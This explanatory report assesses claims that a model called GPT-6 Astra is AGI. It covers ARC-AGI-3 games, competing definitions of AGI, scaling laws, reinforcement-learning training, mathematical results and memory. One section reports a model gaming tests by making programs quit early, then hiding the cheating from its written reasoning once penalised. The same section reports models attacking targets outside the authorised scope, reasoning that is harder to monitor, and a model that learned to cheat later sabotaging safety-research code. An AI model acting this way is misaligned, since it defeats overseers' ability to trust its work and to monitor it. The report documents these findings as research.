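A harness can still raise scores a great deal if people design it for the test. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check that program against everything that has happened so far, and plan moves inside it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Part of that score comes from generous rules. When a game scored below 80, the model got another attempt at a higher reasoning setting, and the better result counted. Even so, the same model scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same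 games within a single month. With Schema, some of the skill at investigating an unknown world belongs to the researchers who wrote the procedure. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it contains no advice about how to explore.

### Astra's shorthand

Because so little carried over between moves, Astra's notes to itself had to be short, and it developed a private notation for them. In one game, where coloured mechanisms grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes in order to the mechanisms with colour codes 8 and 10. In another, it used a few characters to record the player's coordinates, that the player was carrying nothing, and which way the player was facing. It also kept tables of which point on the screen worked which control. Other models take notes too, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.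 ARC Prize describes them as an algebraic shorthand made up on the spot, but not a full programming language.

The notes amounted to a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what its surroundings will do. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. That surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. The foundation now thinks that once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

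In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and modelled the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize does not treat this trial as a comparison with people.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, points out that Astra discards its shorthand after each task and cannot build on it in the next. A person who had played a hundred of these games would presumably start the next one with some useful habits, but Astra starts it with the abilities it had when OpenAI finished training it. Researchers are working separately on lasting memory.

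ARC Prize said at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position in September because the games are narrow. They are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. Real work often has none of these features. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of grid games covers very few of those skills.

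### The competition results of December 2026

The scores so far come from large commercial models running in data centres. ARC Prize also holds an annual competition in which entrants' programs must run on limited hardware without internet access, so they cannot pass the puzzles to Astra. Entrants must publish their methods to win.

Faisal reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Four teams passed the competition's Grand Prize target of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had the highest score at 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 Grand Prize for that test remains unclaimed. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

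*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which used an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on a single graphics card for the games. The model tested its guesses in short bursts of actions. It saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which it could still read after its context window filled up. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone. The competition therefore weakens the idea that only the richest laboratories can build systems that learn this way, although the entrants started from a large model that others had paid to train.

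ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI presented Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, called the model a "generational leap" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, he said people might eventually look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Both men's companies make money from the products they were praising, which is a reason to look at the evidence and give their announcements little weight.

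The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that popularised the term, did so a week later. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or standard of evidence, and says that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation.

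Much of that comparison is about systems other than Astra. For the imitation game, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a human at the same time took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. OpenAI's most impressive announcement that week was a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a more capable internal model produced it. Astra translated the proof into a form that a computer could check.

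The Society draws from this the general rule that one AI system can't necessarily do everything that several can do between them. The rule matters because generality is supposed to be a property of a single system. A company that owned a chess program, a translation program and a robot vacuum cleaner would not have a general intelligence. The rule also applies to failures. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop, run by an AI, that fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The shop opened before Astra came out, so its losses are weak evidence about Astra.

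OpenAI's launch figures also warrant caution. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered numbers. The published figure for Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

### Ten tasks for a bet

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, answered Huang by pointing to a list he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They drew it up at the end of 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They specified that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks, in short, are:

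- follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately
- read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives
- write lively short biographies without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert
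- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

There is good evidence for Astra's ability on two of these tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 results bear directly on learning new games, though those games are much simpler than commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to translating proofs, but covers only a small part of the mathematical literature. Astra's hallucination rate of 4.2% makes it doubtful that it could be trusted with biographies or legal briefs. The Society's rule matters most for the Nobel-level task, because the most striking mathematics came from a different model.

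The test is also very hard to pass. Only seven of the tasks require less than the level of a famous prize, so a system that completes eight has to match the best people alive in at least one field. Few people could complete eight, and a well-educated adult, the standard in the definition that Marcus himself signed, would probably fail most of the professional tasks. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but a system's failure would be only weak evidence against it.

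### Were language models general already?

Some researchers thought AGI had arrived before Astra existed. In a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued that the language models of that year were already general in the ways that matter. Those models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. The essay argued that models can be general and still make plenty of mistakes, and compared them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and often broke down.

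The point about breadth is fair, but AGI also requires skill, and Google DeepMind's researchers found that the chatbots of 2023 fell short of the required skill in most areas. Astra is a much better candidate because it is as broad as those chatbots and much more skilled.

Ben Goertzel, whose book helped to establish the term, took nearly the opposite view in a 2023 paper on language models. He traced many of their practical weaknesses to the way they are built, and argued that steadily improving them would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing, though they might be useful parts of a larger system. Astra's results count against the more pessimistic part of this view, since he would have expected such models to struggle with problems like inferring the rules of an unknown world. But the definition he wrote with Pennachin requires the ability to learn things that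 the system's builders did not anticipate, without specifying whether the learning has to last. Astra satisfies it if a few hours of notes are enough, but not if the system has to be permanently better afterwards.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach treats intelligence as the ability to make models. By that standard, Astra's symbolic notes are a very direct demonstration of intelligence. But in a 2020 commentary, Bach linked the arrival of general AI to a system becoming able to understand itself, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

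Huxiu argues, unconvincingly, that the disagreement among experts itself proves that AGI has not arrived, because nobody would still be arguing if a system had really achieved it. People who mean different things by the term will go on disagreeing however good the machines become.

### The definitions Astra meets and those it does not

The most natural test of Brockman's claim is the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Astra does not meet. The charter requires a system to be autonomous and to outperform people at most paid work, much of which is physical. For computer work, the AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures don't include human scores on the same tasks, so they cannot by themselves establish whether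 Astra outperforms people at computer work. They suggest, however, that Astra fails to complete a good deal of office work.

Reliability is also a problem. According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently on tasks of about 12 hours if the user accepts a 50% success rate, but only about 70 minutes if the user wants 80%. An employer would not call a person with those results highly autonomous.

It also matters which people a system has to beat. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says that beating randomly chosen people is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from members of the public playing a game for the first time. This suits a test of raw learning, where nobody has expertise, but it does not show that Astra could learn accountancy as well as an accountant did.

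| Definition or test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Useful performance across a very wide range of topics and tasks | Meets it, as did the models of 2023 |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Learning to solve problems unknown when it was made | Meets it if the learning need not last |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently | Meets it on small games, untested on most skills |
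| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and outperforming humans at most paid work | Fails |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in ten abilities | No official score |
| Google DeepMind's profile | Comparison with a large sample of adults on ten faculties | No published profile |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten demanding tasks | Good evidence for two |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | No published attempt |

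The coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, needs a robot as well as a model. Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery needs only evaluators, so it is surprising that Astra has no official score on it. A score would show whether Astra, like GPT-5, gets zero for storing long-term memories.

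On this evidence, Brockman's claim is defensible if AGI means broad ability plus quick learning within a session, but it is wrong under the definition his company, OpenAI, adopted in 2018.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

A declaration of AGI by OpenAI used to have legal consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had received rights to its technology in return for investment. Those rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. The arrangement was meant to stop a commercial partner from controlling the most powerful systems, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The press reported in 2024 that the companies had privately defined AGI as systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits, the threshold that METR cites.

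The two companies weakened the clause in October 2025. An independent panel of experts then had to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Some terms still depended on the panel's verdict, including how long OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the contract's AGI trigger with a fixed term.

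A reporter at the September briefing asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term no longer had a connection to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit.

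## How general-purpose models are trained to reason and act

Developers train GPT-6 Astra and its rivals in broadly the same way. They first train a neural network to predict text, which gives it wide knowledge. They then give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make the better attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to years of work on both stages. The leading companies keep most details secret, so the fullest public descriptions come from older papers and from laboratories such as DeepSeek that publish their models' weights.

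### Pretraining

The training data is mostly text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages, then split the rest into tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers. Many recent models also train on images and sound, converted into a similar numerical form.

At each position in the text, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program looks up the token that came next and calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. A probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 1% means a loss of 4.6. The program averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because the next token in the text serves as the right answer, nobody has to label the data, so developers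 can use trillions of tokens.

Predicting text well requires some knowledge of its subject, and a network can't get that knowledge by memorising all its training text, because there is too much to fit in its weights. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for every weight. Networks do memorise passages that occur often, but they reduce the loss further by learning patterns that apply to many passages.

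### The scaling law

Pretraining a large model is so expensive that developers usually do it only once, and they want to know beforehand how large the network should be and how much text it needs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

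L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from experiments. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

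A second formula gives the training compute, C, which some laws now use as a threshold:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains why training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. By this estimate, training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

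DeepMind had spent roughly the same compute on an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The best current estimates of the constants put Gopher's extra loss at about 0.05 from limited size and 0.13 from limited text, bringing its total loss to 2.00. Chinchilla's extra loss is about 0.08 from each, bringing its total to 1.97. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and it cost much less to run.

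The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Halving both extra losses takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, which requires nearly 50 times the compute.

### How researchers corrected it

The 2020 paper recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's training schedule, which was the same for every run and made models trained on less text perform worse than they could have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the two teams counted parameters differently.

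The 2022 paper also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of the 2022 paper's models from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula with its published constants fitted the data badly. The formula also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants are 1.82 for E, 0.348 for a and 0.366 for b, which give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

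Later work has supported the main conclusion while finding smaller faults. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.52 and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.48, so the two grow at nearly the same rate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical methods fit the 2022 data better than the formula. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), Czech, Xu and colleagues found a bias in a popular shortcut for estimating the best size. They estimate that this bias would waste about $1.4 million of computing for Meta's Llama 3, a small amount for a project of that size.

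The figure of 20 training tokens per parameter is often misused. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter.

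### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore first train it on examples of good answers, and often on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Since 2024, much of the improvement in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that software can mark, such as maths problems with known answers, programming tasks with automatic tests, and proofs written for a proof checker.

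DeepSeek published one widely used method, group-relative scoring, in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then works out each attempt's advantage, or how much better it did than the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose one of four attempts is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the weights to make every token of the right attempt more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, and it limits how much the model can change in one step.

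If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. A success counts for more when it is rare. For example, a single right answer among 16 attempts would have an advantage of +3.87.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported using this method on a pretrained model without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and go back when an approach failed, although the training rewarded only the final answer and the layout.

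Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. When they allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original pretrained models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Even if they are right, the added reliability is valuable, because one good answer among hundreds is useless to someone who can't recognise it.

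### Longer reasoning, tools and teams

A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so a model that writes out its reasoning can do more calculation than one that answers at once, and it can build on its intermediate results. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model trained to do this at length. With one attempt at each problem, it solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a US high school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI let the model reason for longer, so developers can now improve answers by using more computing power when the model is run, as well as during training.

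Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, a program called a harness runs it, and the result goes into the model's context window before it writes the next command. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again. Developers can train the model on whole tasks like this, with a reward that depends on whether the tests pass at the end.

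An agent can also work alongside copies of itself. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, reports that roughly 10,000 agents running at once produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Groups of agents worked on different versions of the problem. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, its result went back into the search, and OpenAI's Codex software passed useful ideas between groups. The agents found the proof after 88 hours, and Astra's computer-checkable version took another 17 hours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. At Astra's public prices, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

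OpenAI started the search after hearing a rumour that other people had solved such problems. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related questions for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's own products. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It added that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

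### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each of which, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), solves a well-known open problem. One of the most surprising results that autumn concerned multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, which computers do constantly. Multiplying two n-by-n grids by the usual method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the best possible exponent to be 2.

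The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI published a method with that exponent in October and a proof on 24 November that no method can do better. Doubling the width of very large grids of numbers multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the usual method. The November proof shows by contradiction that no faster algorithm exists, because one could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until they fell below a separately proved minimum. Several mathematicians have found their own proofs of the October result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote a guide to it, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The method won't speed up ordinary computers, because the exponent describes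 how the work grows for extremely large grids.

The Riemann hypothesis was more famous. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

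Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the proof, but certifying it didn't require that. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certified the proof a day later, after confirming that the code compiled, that it proved the statement experts had already agreed on, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. One of the checkers finished in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines.

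Accounts differ on how much of this the AI did. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge himself gives Claude a large share of the credit, and in *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus may be right about the Riemann proof, but the Navier–Stokes proof took less than four days, which left little time for expert coaching. In both cases, people chose the problem and organised the search.

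### Lower scores on office and computer work

The same methods produce weaker results on ordinary professional tasks. The table gives OpenAI's figures for Astra and the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
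| OSWorld 2.0 | Using desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Internal design tasks | Design | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical questions | 60.5% | 63.4% |

A system that solves nearly all of a set of research-level maths problems completes well under half of a set of office workflows. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, however, and the OSWorld score includes credit for partly finished tasks. Progress on the office workflows was fast, with Astra scoring more than twice as high as Sol.

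### Where the method strains

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but much valuable work can't be scored automatically. A program can check a proof in minutes, but it can't determine whether a business strategy is wise or a novel is moving. Physics has the same problem. VentureBeat describes an 83-page theory of quantum gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team, produced with Astra in November. Physicists are still arguing about it because no program can determine whether a theory describes the real world.

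Developers often have another model grade a model's answers against a list of criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench uses such a grader and adjusts the scores for length, presumably because longer answers tend to satisfy more criteria whether or not they are better. A model trained against such a grader can learn to get high scores without doing the task well.

Even an exact check can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a model in training had learned to make programs quit early so that tests appeared to pass. When they penalised it for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. More recently, OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack anything outside the authorised target. With its usual safeguards switched off, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never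 did. Astra's result is an improvement, but OpenAI also found its written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

Long jobs are difficult because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so actual success rates are higher, but Astra's reliability still falls sharply as jobs get longer. Training on long jobs is also inefficient. Group-relative scoring usually gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training on a successful two-hour job reinforces the agent's bad decisions along with its good ones. Telling them apart takes many attempts, each of which is slow and expensive.

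The method also needs far more text than a person does. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for training models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on roughly 10,000 times as many, and Llama 3 on more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, since children also learn from sight, touch and experiment, and no child knows as much law or chemistry as these models do. But it suggests that people learn much more from each sentence. This difference matters most in specialised fields where little text exists.

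### Whether checkable training carries over

The lack of automatic scores in other fields would matter much less if practice at maths and programming also improved everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes AI research. His prediction is about applying the same training to other testable fields, so it does not imply that a model trained on mathematics will become a better manager.

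The best direct evidence comes from smaller models, where gains in maths can carry over to other skills, depending on how the model is trained. Maggie Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), compared more than 20 models and found that most of those that had improved at maths had improved little elsewhere. They then trained one model on maths alone in two ways. The version trained by reinforcement learning also got better at other kinds of reasoning and kept its general skills, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of those skills.

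Bad behavior learned on one task can also carry over to others. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging code meant for safety research.

Astra's scores don't show whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Its smallest gains in the table are in design and medicine, where answers are hard to mark automatically, as one would expect if carry-over were weak. Its large gain on office workflows may not be due to carry-over, because OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train a frontier model on checkable tasks alone and then test it on everything else.

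## Memory and learning after training

A new accountant is slow in the first month. After a year they know which clients send receipts late and which spreadsheet has a mistake in it, and they may keep improving for years. An AI model in the same job usually doesn't improve this way, because its developer stops changing its weights before release. A model can learn within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the next session starts from the same weights. Developers release better models every few months, but a new model knows nothing more about that office.

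Models lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from new experience after training without losing old skills. Many researchers count this among the main gaps between models and people. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called the lack of methods for it a key barrier to AGI. Nine years later, GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a strict standard for claiming continual learning, under which a system must keep learning throughout without being reset or told when the task changes.

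Companies have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the cost of training equipment, the risk that the model forgets other things, and the need to repeat safety tests after every update. Customers also share one set of weights, so a model that learned from one company's files might reveal them to another. And everyday work rarely comes with a score to train on. There are exceptions, such as Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

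### Context, summaries, notes and retrieval

The simplest memory is the context window. It keeps the exact wording of everything in it, and the model can use a new fact at once. But the contents disappear when the session ends, so the model has to process them again in each new session that needs them, and the space runs out quickly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models on a card game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. Models fill a window of 250,000 tokens several times in each playthrough. At that rate, a working year would produce hundreds of millions of tokens, while the largest windows in common use hold about a million.

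Compaction, or summarising old material to free space, keeps the outline of what happened but loses details that may matter later. It can also help the model work better, because a nearly full window slightly impairs performance, according to OpenAI. How often to summarise depends on the model. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its harness summarised at 250,000 tokens than when it summarised with the window about 90% full, while the same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points.

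An agent can also write notes in files. The notes survive the end of a session, and people can read and correct them, but the agent loses anything it did not write down. Agents are also not very good at editing their notes. When the auditing firm Generality Labs reviewed Epoch AI's test in July, it found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

If an agent only adds notes, it has more to read before each new task. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that the amount to read grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but stays constant if the agent keeps its notes in a store and retrieves a fixed number of relevant ones. Retrieval can therefore handle years of records. It fails when the search misses the right note, or when the agent doesn't realise there is anything to look for.

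Anyone can copy stored notes, which gives them an advantage over human experience. In *Learning on the Job*, two models built up stores of lessons from simulated bank customer service, then each used the other's store on tasks that neither could solve unaided. The lessons transferred, but they were unusually good because the researchers had supplied the correct resolution after each failure.

### Whether agents improve with practice

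*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested these kinds of memory on sequences of related problems in six fields, from software to disease forecasting. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It should need fewer queries as it learns the layout, but halfway through the layout changes and some of what it learned becomes wrong.

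A strong model might do well on all this without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system with no memory of earlier problems and calculated:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4%. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite evidence against it.

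Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory, but their results show this for only some of them. With GPT-5.4, plain context gained 20.1%. A system that keeps rewriting a playbook gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much, while Mem0, a retrieval system, gained 20.2%. The sequences were also only tens of problems long, which favours keeping everything in context.

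Epoch AI's board game test shows change over time more clearly. A model plays ten times and only the better of its last two playthroughs counts, so it can use the first eight to explore. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of learning at the start of July, and Epoch AI reported that models had shown no improvement across 30 playthroughs. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one version of the test, and other frontier models were achieving two or three more. The models had become better at taking notes, while the way the test stored memories had stayed the same.

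GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, mostly thanks to one very powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned. (The best human player had used it too.)

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures learning within a single long job. Its 134 tasks last at least 12 hours each and give the agent feedback as it works. Averaged over all the tasks, scores closely follow this curve:

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

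S_max is the score the agent would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how sharply the score rises. If t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1, the agent reaches 67% of its ceiling after 6 hours and 80% after 12. ByteDance compared models released since September 2025 and found that learning speed doubled roughly every three months. The curve records the best score so far, so an agent could raise it just by trying many times. But agents that kept their experience did better than those that started afresh on each attempt, so some of the improvement is real learning.

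### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing the weights would make learning permanent, but it can destroy skills the network already has. Because the same weights serve many skills, training a network on a new task also changes weights that earlier tasks depend on. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since the 1980s.

One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. This works, but the developer has to keep examples of everything the network should remember, and train on them again each time. Kirkpatrick's team at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most to the old task. While learning task B, the network minimises:

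L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the loss on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of task A. F_i, known as the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on A would rise if that weight moved. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that are more important to task A.

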